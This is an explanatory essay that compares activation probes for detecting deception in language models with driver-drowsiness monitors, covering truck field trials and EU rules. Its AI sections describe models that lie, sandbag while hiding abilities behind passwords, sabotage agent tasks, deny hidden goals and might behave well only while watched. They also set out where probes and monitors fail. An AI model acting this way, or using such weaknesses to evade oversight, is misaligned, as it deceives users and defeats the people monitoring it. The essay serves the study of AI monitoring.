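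One of the probe's mistakes suggests that it may have learned to detect when the model steps out of its role. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two of its planes crashed, the model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

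Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confusion in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, and compared these answers with the models' normal ones. Most of the eight earlier probe types they tested did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers followed a prompt to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

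They also asked the model for the sum of 7 and 6, with the answer in square brackets. The reply "[11]" is false but follows the formatting instruction, while "(13)" is true but breaks it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful. Because training teaches models to be honest, lying and disobedience often go together, and the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe whose training data included instructions to answer falsely, and it scored at least 0.976 on all their tests with Llama. But they designed it around the weaknesses they were testing for, and they expect it to have others.

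Training a truth probe only on honest behaviour can reverse its scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on models following honest instructions had an AUROC near zero when the models deceived. An AUROC of zero means that a probe scores every false example above every true one, so these probes were detecting something closely related to the truth. In an honest model, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe can learn to detect either one. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1.

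### The strongest results so far

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations from 28 sources. Some probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task from a user and, in some runs, also a hidden instruction to do something harmful. After each action, they added a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. Answering "No" would be a lie if the agent had worked on the hidden task. They compared the probe's scores with "Yes" and then "No" filled in as the agent's reply.

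The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two agent benchmarks, slightly higher than the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. The probes' lead was larger when false alarms had to be rare. On the largest Qwen model, at a false-positive rate of 1% of steps, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the false-positive rate might be different on new tasks. They name false positives as a likely obstacle to practical use.

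These results are much better than the earlier ones, and the variety of the training data is probably one reason. A large amount of data isn't enough on its own, because one of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained on about 130,000 responses, all of one type, and had the worst score on the square-brackets test. They did not test the newer probes, so it is unclear whether those share this weakness.

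### One false statement, four explanations

Before researchers can score a probe, they have to label each example as honest or deceptive. Suppose that a company's AI assistant can see that a parcel will arrive on Friday, but tells the customer that it will arrive on Wednesday. The customer sees the same message under each of these explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What a researcher could check |
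|---|---|---|
| Error | The model misread the record | Does it say "Friday" when there is no reason to say anything else? |
| Role-play | The model treated the conversation as fiction | Does it give the true date when told to stop pretending? |
| Obedience | The company told the model to promise Wednesday | Does the false date disappear along with the instruction? |
| Lie | The model wanted the customer to believe it | Does it change its story if the customer can see the record? |

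A deception probe should detect only lies, but each check for whether a false statement is a lie can mislead. Researchers usually rule out error by asking the model the same question in a neutral setting and assuming that its belief stays the same under pressure. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt may change the belief itself. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to give its real identity. They think Gemini had come to believe the prompt, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying.

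Role-play is hard to rule out because researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to deceive. In one MASK scenario, the model guards a secret facility and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it and also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK's rules count this answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing for a character, and an author who writes a character's lie is not lying to the reader. Chughtai, who helped build the original probe, now argues alongside Smith and Nanda that the insider-trading test has the same weakness.

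Obedience can also look like deception. In another test, a user asked a dangerous question, demanded a single letter as the answer and said that a wrong answer would prevent harm. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not have admitted this. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

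Even a false statement that passes all these checks may be only a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The dog misleads its owner, but perhaps without knowing what the owner believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing much the same. The researchers are most worried about strategic deception, in which a model says something because of the effect it will have on someone's beliefs. To recognise this, they need to know the model's goals as well as its beliefs. They can often guess that an animal wants food or safety, but a language model's goals are much less clear. A chatbot that only produces text also takes no other actions that could contradict its words.

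Most researchers study models that they have told to lie, because models rarely lie otherwise. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with lies it told when a scenario only gave it a reason to. Probes trained on unprompted deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on unprompted deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unprompted deception. The difference was much larger when probes also had to distinguish inventing facts from leaving them out, and those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of unprompted inventions. The experiment used one model, and another AI model judged which of its unprompted answers were deceptive, but the results suggest that testing a probe on instructed lies can make it look better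 than it is.

### Aiming at something easier to label

One way to reduce the problem is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this target. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear proof of it, the model says it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model must have learned it to do well in training. Nearly all their training examples rely on the first kind, so anyone can check those labels by reading the conversations.

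This avoids judging intent but still requires a decision about whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues label a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when it fits the character the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with non-paying users. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to non-paying users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may sincerely believe that it has no hidden goal. Under a definition tied to one fixed set of beliefs, the same result could count as a serious failure.

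Researchers can also use the model's written reasoning to label examples. A written plan to mislead the user is strong evidence of deception. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show whether a probe detects such deception. Sleep researchers face a similar problem when they count only microsleeps with closed eyes.

### Probes for properties that researchers can check

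Labelling is much easier when a probe predicts something with a definite answer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) counts a program as correct if it passes all its tests. Using two language models, the paper compares probes and other methods for predicting whether a program is correct and whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on it is right. It then measures how much accuracy each method loses when the programming language or the set of problems changes.

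For one of the models, the best probe of its verdicts outperformed a simpler method based on the probability the model assigned to its own "yes" or "no". The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher under familiar conditions and 0.09 higher in a new programming language. No method of checking verdicts transferred reliably to a new set of problems. Predictions about the programs themselves transferred better, but mainly because the methods recognised difficult problems. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. A deception probe could take a similar shortcut by recognising situations in which models tend to lie, rather than actual lies. For code, researchers can detect the shortcut by running the tests on each solution.

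When answers can be checked, researchers can also measure how much worse a probe performs on a different model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each example by its distance from a fixed set of reference examples, so that one probe could work on several models. Moving probes that predicted the right answers to quiz questions barely changed the average AUROC on a set of science questions (from 0.994 to 0.992), but lowered it from 0.891 to 0.725 on questions designed around common misconceptions.

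In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari gave models lists of eight randomly matched pairs of words and asked for the partner of one word. The researchers made up the pairs, so they knew every right answer. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the right word from its activations 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed words. Pushing the activations towards the probe's answer also corrected some mistakes, unlike in the experiments on hallucinations. These models had no apparent reason to lie. Finding the truth in a model's activations therefore does not prove deception, because a model can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one by accident.

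### Looking for an equivalent of sleep deprivation

In the 1998 test of PERCLOS, sleep deprivation produced the hidden state, and researchers measured its consequences by recording lapses. The closest equivalent to sleep deprivation is training a model to have a known hidden property. Researchers call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The equivalent of lapses would be harmful actions, such as sabotage, that researchers can record without using the probe.

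*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model organism that always uses the word "incidentally" in answers about physics. It denies having a hidden goal unless the user gives a password, in which case it describes the goal correctly. The researchers know about the goal from the training and can confirm it from both the answers and the confession. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used passwords similarly. Its sandbagging models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it, which showed that they were hiding an ability they still had. Comparing a model's scores with and without the password resembles testing the same volunteer rested and tired.

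Model organisms also allow a test that ordinary examples can't provide. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, a text monitor had no evidence to distinguish them, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. FAR.AI's article gives a reason to expect such results to generalise. A model that deceives strategically has to keep its story consistent across many situations, which probably requires it to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. If natural and artificial deception both depend on such a representation, a probe could learn it from artificial examples.

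The comparison is limited because staying awake makes people drowsy whatever anyone believes about drowsiness, while training may change what a model says without changing what it believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms. The AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and only 0.63 for the last, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal. When they put an example of its behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may well be right, and they used evidence besides the probe. But they questioned the label only after the probe's results conflicted with it, and a probe is hard to prove wrong if its failures can be treated as labelling errors. Dinges and colleagues had guarded against this by fixing the scores before anyone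 compared them with the lapses.

The volunteers in 1998 were also 14 different men, whereas all eight model organisms came from the same Qwen model. On these models, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Models that try harder to hide a goal might be harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform may have no concept of itself as sandbagging, so it may differ from one that reached the same behaviour by reasoning. In their blind test, deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as using double negatives.

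Testing a probe against harmful consequences avoids the question of what the agent believes, and for many purposes it may be enough. A company that wants to stop sabotage can test whether a probe flags sabotage without deciding whether the agent was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues consider such concrete targets promising. But harmful consequences are less reliable evidence of deception than lapses are of drowsiness. An agent can delete a database by honest mistake, and a successful lie may do no visible harm for months. A strategic deceiver might also behave well while anyone is recording the outcomes, whereas a drowsy driver doesn't choose when to lapse.

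The existing tests therefore support using probes to detect specific behaviours in models similar to those tested, but not yet as general detectors of deception. An experiment closer to the one in 1998 would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could instil a hidden goal in several unrelated models, by different methods and to different degrees, and finalise the probe's scores before seeing how much harm each model did. PERCLOS became trusted because it rose and fell with the lapses as people became sleepier, whereas most deception benchmarks test only whether a probe can tell two groups of examples apart.

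## Two truck trials: raw alerts and alerts checked by people

PERCLOS became well regarded through laboratory work in which trained people scored each man's eyelids by hand from video. A warning device has to do the scoring itself in a moving cab, while the driver keeps turning to look at the mirrors. Two large trials tested such devices in working trucks. In the United States, drivers heard alarms straight from the device, and about 95% of the alerts that researchers later checked were false. In Australia, analysts checked each alert on video before it reached the driver's employer, and recorded drowsiness events fell by 94%, though the company that made the system also counted the events.

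### A drowsiness alarm in 46 trucks

The US Department of Transportation began its field test in 2002. Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues (2009) analysed the results in *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers*. The test followed 102 drivers from three freight companies in 46 trucks, for about 48,000 hours and 2.4 million miles. Cameras filmed the driver's face and the road throughout, so the researchers could see what the driver was doing when the device raised an alarm.

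The device was an early prototype with an infrared camera on the dashboard, which estimated PERCLOS continuously. It worked only at 35 miles per hour or more and in dim light. A switch let drivers choose how sensitive it was:

| Setting | Time window | First tone | Full alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 minute | 8% (4.8 seconds) | 12% (7.2 seconds) |
| Medium | 3 minutes | 9% (16.2 seconds) | 12% (21.6 seconds) |
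| Low | 5 minutes | 10% (30 seconds) | 12% (36 seconds) |

The first warning was a single tone. If PERCLOS then rose to 12%, the device repeated its alarm every second until the driver pressed a button. A display then showed the longest eye closure and the number of warnings so far. All three windows were much shorter than the 20 minutes that Dinges and colleagues had suggested, but a 20-minute window could have delayed the warning considerably.

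The test group had 78 drivers and the control group had 24. For the control group, the device recorded when it would have sounded an alarm but stayed silent throughout. The test group was supposed to drive for two weeks with the device silent, then for about nine weeks with alarms. The researchers could therefore compare the same drivers with and without alarms, and compare them with drivers who never heard one.

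Practical problems stretched the silent period to 39 days on average, while the alarm period lasted about nine weeks, as planned. Some trucks broke down, and researchers had to meet drivers between deliveries to switch the alarms on. Of the 41 devices, 29 had at least one technical fault, and loudspeakers came loose inside the casing 24 times. The main analysis left out six drivers because of such problems, leaving 73 in the test group and 23 in the control group.

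### One valid alert in twenty

During the test, the researchers discovered a serious flaw in the prototype. If the camera could not find the driver's eyes, the software counted them as closed, so a glance at a mirror or down at a logbook raised PERCLOS. On the high setting, five seconds of mirror checks within a minute could trigger a first tone, so a careful driver might well have set off more alarms than a careless one.

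Blanco and colleagues limited their analysis to alerts in near-darkness with at least half an hour of continuous driving at 35 miles per hour or more. These conditions should have suited the device, and they excluded most stop-and-go traffic and manoeuvring in car parks. The device still produced 74,638 alerts for 90 drivers, including those it recorded silently. Reviewers watched the minute of video before 15,386 of these alerts and counted an alert as valid if slow eye closure had caused it. They judged 721 (4.69%) to be valid. For half the drivers, the share was 1.3% or less, and 31 drivers had no valid alerts among those checked.

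Because drowsiness is rare, even a fairly good monitor can produce a similar figure. But this device did not even measure eyelid closure properly. Its PERCLOS values had a correlation of only 0.09 with values that people had scored from video of the same 294 moments. The two values differed by 7 percentage points on average, which is nearly as large as the 8% threshold for a first tone on the high setting.

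The 1998 experiment validated PERCLOS scored by hand, but a device that calculates it differently needs its own test. Activation probes probably need retesting too, because a probe that works on researchers' test conversations may fail in a product, where the conversations are longer or the model has changed.

The 4.69% figure is approximate because the sample was not random. Reviewers moved on to a driver's next week after finding seven valid alerts, watching 20 alerts without finding a valid one, or watching 50 in total. The true share could be higher or lower. The reviewers also did not check periods without alerts, so the test gives a rough idea of the device's precision but not of its sensitivity.

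The reviewers made mistakes too. A more experienced colleague agreed with 98% of their "invalid" verdicts but only 52% of their "valid" ones. This was another case of the base-rate problem, because so few alerts were valid that occasional mistakes about invalid ones made up almost half of the "valid" verdicts. Blanco and colleagues therefore had inspectors recheck every alert marked valid. The reviewers could step through the video frame by frame, which people checking alarms in real time can rarely do.

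### What drivers did after a valid alert

Blanco and colleagues analyzed the 721 valid alerts separately to find out whether accurate warnings would help. In the silent period, drivers in the test group kept driving for an average of 59 minutes after a valid alert before stopping for at least ten minutes. When they could hear the alarms, they kept driving for an average of 66 minutes. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but it does not suggest that alarms made drivers stop sooner. In the five minutes after an alert, drivers most often looked around, shifted in their seats or touched their faces, and they did so about as often when the device was silent.

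In surveys, drivers said they often responded to an alarm by phoning someone or rolling down a window instead of stopping. They had all attended a two-hour course on managing drowsiness, so they presumably knew that neither replaces sleep. But stopping a truck takes time, and there may be nowhere safe to park. Blanco and colleagues warn that alarms will frustrate drivers who cannot act on them. The alarms also made little difference to how much the drivers slept, about 5.5 hours a day in the silent period and 5.7 afterwards.

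The device's own measurements were more encouraging. In the test group, it measured PERCLOS as 1.44 percentage points lower with alarms than without, a statistically significant difference. But people who scored PERCLOS from video of random moments found no significant change.

The alarms may have reduced drowsiness only when the device was working. The hand-scored moments included daytime driving, which could have hidden an improvement at night. Alternatively, drivers may have learned to avoid false alarms. Discussing a different result, Blanco and colleagues suggest that drivers may have changed their posture or looked at the mirrors less often. This would have lowered the device's PERCLOS values without making anyone more alert, and made driving more dangerous. The researchers did not study where drivers looked, so they could not test this.

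### Too few crashes to judge safety

Blanco and colleagues also counted 1,124 safety-critical events, which included 28 crashes, as well as near-crashes and less serious conflicts in which someone had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. They found no significant difference in these events between driving with and without alarms.

This is weak evidence against drowsiness alarms, because the device was operating during only 36% of the driving hours in the analysis. It was on standby during 23 of the 28 crashes because the truck was too slow or the light too bright, so even a perfectly accurate alarm with these restrictions could have prevented few of the crashes. The other five crashes are far too few to compare the groups. In a separate test, the device also failed to find the eyes of a driver with glasses, and the trial otherwise excluded people who wore glasses at the wheel.

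### Guardian and its human analysts

The Australian company Seeing Machines built a camera system, now sold as Guardian, in which people check the alerts. Researchers at Monash University studied it in a large Australian freight fleet between 2011 and 2015 and published the results in 2017. Their data covered 342 trucks and almost 80 million kilometres.

Guardian's camera takes 60 images of the driver's face per second under infrared light, which works by day and night and passes through most sunglasses. The software was trained on recordings of more than 500 drowsy drivers. It uses the opening and shape of the eyelids, the pupils and the position of the head. It counts an event only if the eyes are closed for at least 1.5 seconds. Guardian responds to a single long closure, whereas PERCLOS adds up closures over several minutes. Guardian is therefore better suited to catching a microsleep,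 but by then the driver is already in danger.

If the software cannot track the eyelids, it discards those images instead of treating the eyes as closed. This avoids the American prototype's worst source of false alarms, but a drowsy driver whose sunglasses block the infrared light might never trigger an alarm. Designers of any monitor have to decide whether to treat a missing signal as a warning sign, which risks false alarms, or ignore it, which risks missing real danger.

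When Guardian detects an event, it vibrates the driver's seat for four seconds and plays a spoken warning or a tone. It also sends the event to a centre run by Seeing Machines. There a trained analyst watches three seconds of video, looks at the truck's speed, acceleration and location, and decides whether the driver was drowsy. If so, the centre notifies the freight company, whose dispatchers can talk to the driver, recommend a break or send someone to take over.

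The driver thus receives every alarm, including the false ones, but the employer learns only of those that an analyst has confirmed. This division is sensible because the driver's warning could not wait for an analyst. Without alerts, the average event lasted 2.5 seconds, during which the truck travelled 37 metres. An unnecessary vibration is also a minor annoyance, whereas taking a driver off the road by mistake is expensive and might damage the driver's reputation. The analyst's check comes too late to affect the event that triggered it, but it can help prevent later ones.

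An AI company could divide its responses in a similar way, though this is an inference from the truck system. An activation probe's alarm could immediately pause an agent that is about to delete a file, but a person would check the alarm before the company suspended the user's account.

### A 94% drop in recorded events

The Monash researchers compared three periods. In the first, the system only recorded events. In the second, it also warned drivers, and in the third, the centre notified the drivers' employer as well. Analysts checked the events in all three periods.

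| | No alerts | Alarm in the cab | Cab alarm and employer notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a confirmed event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Confirmed events per 1,000 hours of driving | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Adjusted change from the silent period | | 66% lower | 94% lower |

The adjusted figures account for hours driven and differences between trucks. The number of trucks grew as the company installed more systems, so the later periods included different vehicles and routes. But the 16 trucks that appeared in all three periods had similar reductions, of 69% and 97%. An earlier five-month study of 49 trucks in South Africa, using the same technology, found a 93% reduction when both drivers and employers received alerts.

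These events were eye closures that the camera had detected and an analyst had confirmed. The Monash researchers had no data on crashes, near-crashes or trucks drifting out of their lanes. The analysts could reject false alarms but could not add events that the camera had missed, so the count would also have fallen if drivers had started turning their faces away or wearing sunglasses that blocked the infrared light. Nothing in the study suggests that they did, but it had no independent measure of drowsiness that could rule this out. The American test had such a measure, hand-scored video, which did not confirm the improvement that the device had recorded.

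Seeing Machines also had a financial interest in the result. It paid for the study, extracted the data from its own records and employed the analysts. One of the researchers became its chief scientific officer for human factors in 2014. The analysts might have become more reluctant to confirm an event once doing so meant reporting a driver to the employer. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts could have been biased but consider the effect minimal. They point out that the analysts followed set rules, the freight companies could watch the footage themselves, and hiding events could have exposed Seeing Machines to legal claims.

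The study also had no control group. The freight company introduced new information on drowsiness and health in 2011, as the silent period began, and may later have changed how it managed drivers in other ways. The data did not identify individual drivers, so the researchers could not tell whether the same people had become less drowsy or the company had moved some of them to other work. These problems make the exact size of the reduction doubtful. But the drop was so large, and so similar within the 16 trucks, that at least part of it probably came from the alerts.

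### Why telling the employer may have helped

The event rate was 83% lower with the employer involved than with the cab alarm alone. The Monash researchers did not know what the company did after each call, so they could not explain the difference. Dispatchers may have replaced drowsy drivers before a second event. Drivers may also have slept more, or stopped sooner, because they knew their employer would find out.

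Both explanations depend on the alarm reaching someone who can change the driver's work. In the American test, only the driver, who still had a delivery to make, heard the alarm. A dispatcher can postpone a delivery. The Australian freight company already had a well-developed safety programme, and the researchers caution that firms without one may not get the same results. They also note that drivers of private cars have no dispatcher.

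Involving the employer could also turn drivers against a monitor. Trucking managers interviewed for Blanco and colleagues' report expected drivers to see such a device as a way to watch them and find reasons to fire them. The managers thought drivers would accept it more readily if the company explained how it would use the data and did not punish anyone based on it.

### Newer evidence from fleets

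Seeing Machines, which makes Guardian, still advertises the reduction in events. Its *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) describes the system as "proven to reduce fatigue-related driver events by more than 90%". "Proven" is too strong for a before-and-after comparison, and a customer could easily take "events" to mean accidents.

Seeing Machines (2020) also reports on a three-year project with Monash University, the freight company Ron Finemore Transport and Volvo Trucks Australia to study the risks truck drivers face and improve the technology. Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers* reports that the alerts covered distraction as well as drowsiness and went to the monitoring centre by satellite. Alerting on distraction gives the company more to act on but produces more alarms, and a driver looking at a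 phone needs a different response from one who needs sleep.

Other organisations have asked whether the alerts are accurate and whether people want them. The forestry company TimberWest started an evaluation of Guardian with two of its contractors, according to a report on the website of Canada's BC Forest Safety Council (2021). The evaluation counted false positives and alerts that analysts had reclassified, and collected the opinions of drivers and managers. The contractors volunteered, so they may have been keener on the system than most contractors.

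In Australia, the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) arranged interviews with 80 employees of 12 freight and bus companies. *Serious Safety Challenges*, a trade press article in PowerTorque, reports that the industry saw the technology as a potential "game changer". This suggests companies are willing to use such systems, but opinions cannot show whether crashes became less common.

Testing drivers before they set off is an alternative to monitoring them on the road. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA describes a three-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance test on a tablet. Drivers who failed it had about nine more lane deviations on their next drive and up to 24 more near-crash events. Unlike the Guardian study, this comparison checks the test result against a separate measure of driving. Testing before departure also gives far more lead time, because the employer can find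 another driver before the truck leaves. But NHVR's *Review of Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology* (2019) calls tests before work unsuitable for monitoring drivers continuously, so a driver who passes at six in the evening may still be falling asleep at four in the morning.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it does not. A truck driver complies by pulling over after an alarm, and relies on the device by driving on through the night because it has stayed quiet. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed events give them a reason to rely less.

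A driver can reasonably trust a monitor's silence while doubting its alarms. Most alarms from the invented drowsiness monitor described earlier are false, so the driver has reason to doubt each one. But the driver is drowsy in only about one of every 580 silent minutes, so the silence is right 99.8% of the time. Lowering the alarm threshold would make silence more reliable and alarms less reliable.

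Alert fatigue is mainly a loss of compliance. In the surveys, most of the American truck drivers said they seldom ignored the device and had not stopped relying on it despite the false alarms. Judging by the laboratory experiments of Manzey and colleagues, the drivers should have been very likely to stop responding, because only about one alert in twenty was valid.

These answers are evidence against a simple account in which false alarms make people abandon a monitor, but they have limits. The survey analysis included only 33 drivers from the test group, and they were describing their own behaviour. The full alarm also repeated every second until the driver pressed a button, so it was hard to ignore completely, and drivers may have counted pressing the button or opening a window as a response. They could often tell why an alarm had sounded, because they knew whether they had just checked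 a mirror. Being able to check alarms this way may have kept them responding, as it did for participants in the laboratory.

However, drivers did not stop any sooner after a valid alert when they could hear it than when they could not. Perhaps people keep making small responses to an unreliable alarm, such as pressing a button, long after they have stopped making disruptive ones, such as interrupting a delivery. But drivers might have refused to stop even for a perfectly accurate alarm, so the test cannot establish that false alarms were the cause.

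Some evidence suggests that the false alarms did harm. Blanco and colleagues found that drivers who disliked the device tended to have a lower share of valid alerts, although this comparison included only 14 people. Drivers had expected the device to make them safer, but after using it they were mostly neutral about whether it had. The researchers suggest that drivers may have become so used to invalid alerts that they no longer took the valid ones as a reason to sleep more.

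Relying too much on a monitor is also a danger. Drivers who could hear the alarms had slightly more valid alerts than the control group, by a fraction of an alert per week. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have pushed themselves further because they trusted the device to warn them when they needed rest. With so small a difference, this is little more than a possibility. Such reliance would matter most in daylight, when the device was on standby and the lack of an alarm didn't show that the driver was alert. Similarly, a company would be relying on an AI monitor if it stopped reading transcripts because its probe had not raised an alarm.

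### Correct alerts that nobody needs

An accurate alarm can still be useless. A driver who knows they are tired and is about to turn into a rest area gains nothing from a drowsiness alert, yet it interrupts them as much as a false alarm would.

For *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues recorded 885,241 collision warnings and automatic interventions in 150 trucks from late 2013 into 2015. They examined 6,000 of these on video. They called an alert false if it responded to something irrelevant, such as a bridge overhead, and advisory if it was correct but did not require an immediate response. The ranges below show the results for two manufacturers' systems.

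| Type of alert | False | Advisory | Immediate response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object ahead | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |
| Following too closely | 1–3% | 97–99% | Less than 1% |
| Leaving the lane | 1–2% | 65–76% | 22–34% |
| Collision likely | 4–15% | 70–87% | 9–15% |
| Automatic braking | 0.4–27% | 13–68% | 31–60% |

Better sensors could remove most of the false warnings about stationary objects, but they would barely reduce the warnings for following too closely, because nearly all of those were correct. Drivers received roughly 300 to 500 following-distance warnings per 70 hours of driving. To reduce that number, a manufacturer would have to change when the system warns, for example by letting drivers follow more closely before it sounds.

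Svenson and colleagues think an advisory alert, such as a quiet reminder to leave more space, can be appropriate if it sounds less urgent than a collision warning. They are more concerned about alerts that drivers cannot tell apart. The stationary-object warning was about as urgent as the collision warning, so a driver who had heard many false warnings about bridges might also distrust a real warning about a braking car.

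The same distinction applies to the 721 valid alerts in the American drowsiness test. Reviewers called them valid because the driver's eyelids had closed slowly, but did not ask whether the driver needed the alert. So the share of alerts that were both correct and useful was probably below 4.69%. Guardian's analysts can remove false alarms before they reach the employer, but a confirmed alert is still useless if the dispatcher has no spare driver and the next place to park is an hour away.

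AI monitors can also produce correct but useless alerts. Suppose a probe detects conversations about dangerous pathogens, and a vaccine researcher asks a model about one of them for legitimate work. The probe correctly flags the conversation, but nobody needs to intervene. A more accurate probe would flag it even more reliably, so to avoid the unnecessary alert, the company would have to change what the probe looks for or what happens after an alarm.

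## European and UN rules: a minimum for detection and none for false alarms

Since the two truck trials, European law has made drowsiness monitors compulsory in new vehicles. The law sets a minimum rate for detecting drowsy drivers but no limit on false alarms, so a device whose alarms were false as often as the American prototype's could in principle pass.

### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers cars, buses, vans and trucks that can go faster than 70 km/h. It applies to new models from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which the Council of the European Union's *Cover Note* (2021) reproduces.

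The monitor must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7, "sleepy, no effort to keep awake". It must analyse how the driver handles the vehicle, for example through steering or lane position, and carmakers may add other signals. It switches on above 70 km/h and has to work only on multi-lane roads with visible markings. The *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* by TRL, a British transport research organisation, points out that the monitor therefore gives no safety benefit to people who drive only in towns, such as many taxi drivers.

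Carmakers test their own monitors on people, because the Commission concluded that no machine could fully reproduce a drowsy driver's behaviour. At least ten participants drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver with their own pedals. The ten cannot include anyone who helped develop the monitor. Once participants show signs of sleepiness, they rate their sleepiness on the KSS about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the monitor's warnings during the test, since a chime could rouse a participant before the next rating.

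An independent testing organisation then reviews the results and runs a short test that the carmaker has designed to trigger the warning. The monitor passes if it gives one warning, and the testers may repeat a failed attempt twice. This test confirms that the monitor can give a warning, but not that it does so at the right time.

### Scoring one drive

Suppose that a participant gives the ratings 6, 6, 7 and 8 at minutes 40, 45, 50 and 55, and one more at minute 60. The rule scores this invented drive as follows:

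| What happens | Score | Effect on the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at minute 43, between the two 6s | False positive | None |
| Warning at minute 48, between 6 and 7 | True positive | Counts as a success and ends the run |
| No warning, and the last rating is 8 | False negative | Counts as a failure |
| No warning, and the last rating is 7 | True negative, recorded as an outlier | None |
| No warning, and the last rating is 6 | Ratings probably unreliable | Run excluded |

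The scoring favours the monitor. A warning counts as a success if the rating before or after it is at least 7, but silence counts as a failure only if the driver reaches 8. A driver who stays at 7 for an hour without a warning is therefore not counted as a failure. This leniency has some justification, because a driver whose ratings go up and down may be close to the threshold or using the scale inconsistently. But it makes the resulting sensitivity higher than it would be if every drowsy stretch counted.

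### The pass mark

The carmaker calculates each participant's sensitivity by dividing true positives by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The monitor passes if the average sensitivity is above 40%. On an open road, the requirement drops to 35%.

An average can hide large differences between people. A monitor that always worked for five participants and never for the other five would average 50% and pass. The Commission therefore prefers a second option, in which the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval must be above 20%. It takes this to mean that the monitor detects more than 20% of drowsy episodes for 95% of participants. But carmakers need to meet only one of the two criteria.

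Ten participants are also too few for a precise estimate. If each completes one simulator drive, the monitor needs at least five successes. A monitor that detects only 30% of drowsy episodes would have a 15% chance of reaching five.

The regulation defines false positives and true negatives, but neither affects the test result. Its only requirement on false alarms is a general one that the design should "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving. Carmakers may also exclude participants who produced neither a true positive nor a false negative, so someone who stayed alert throughout and heard ten false alarms could be left out of the results.

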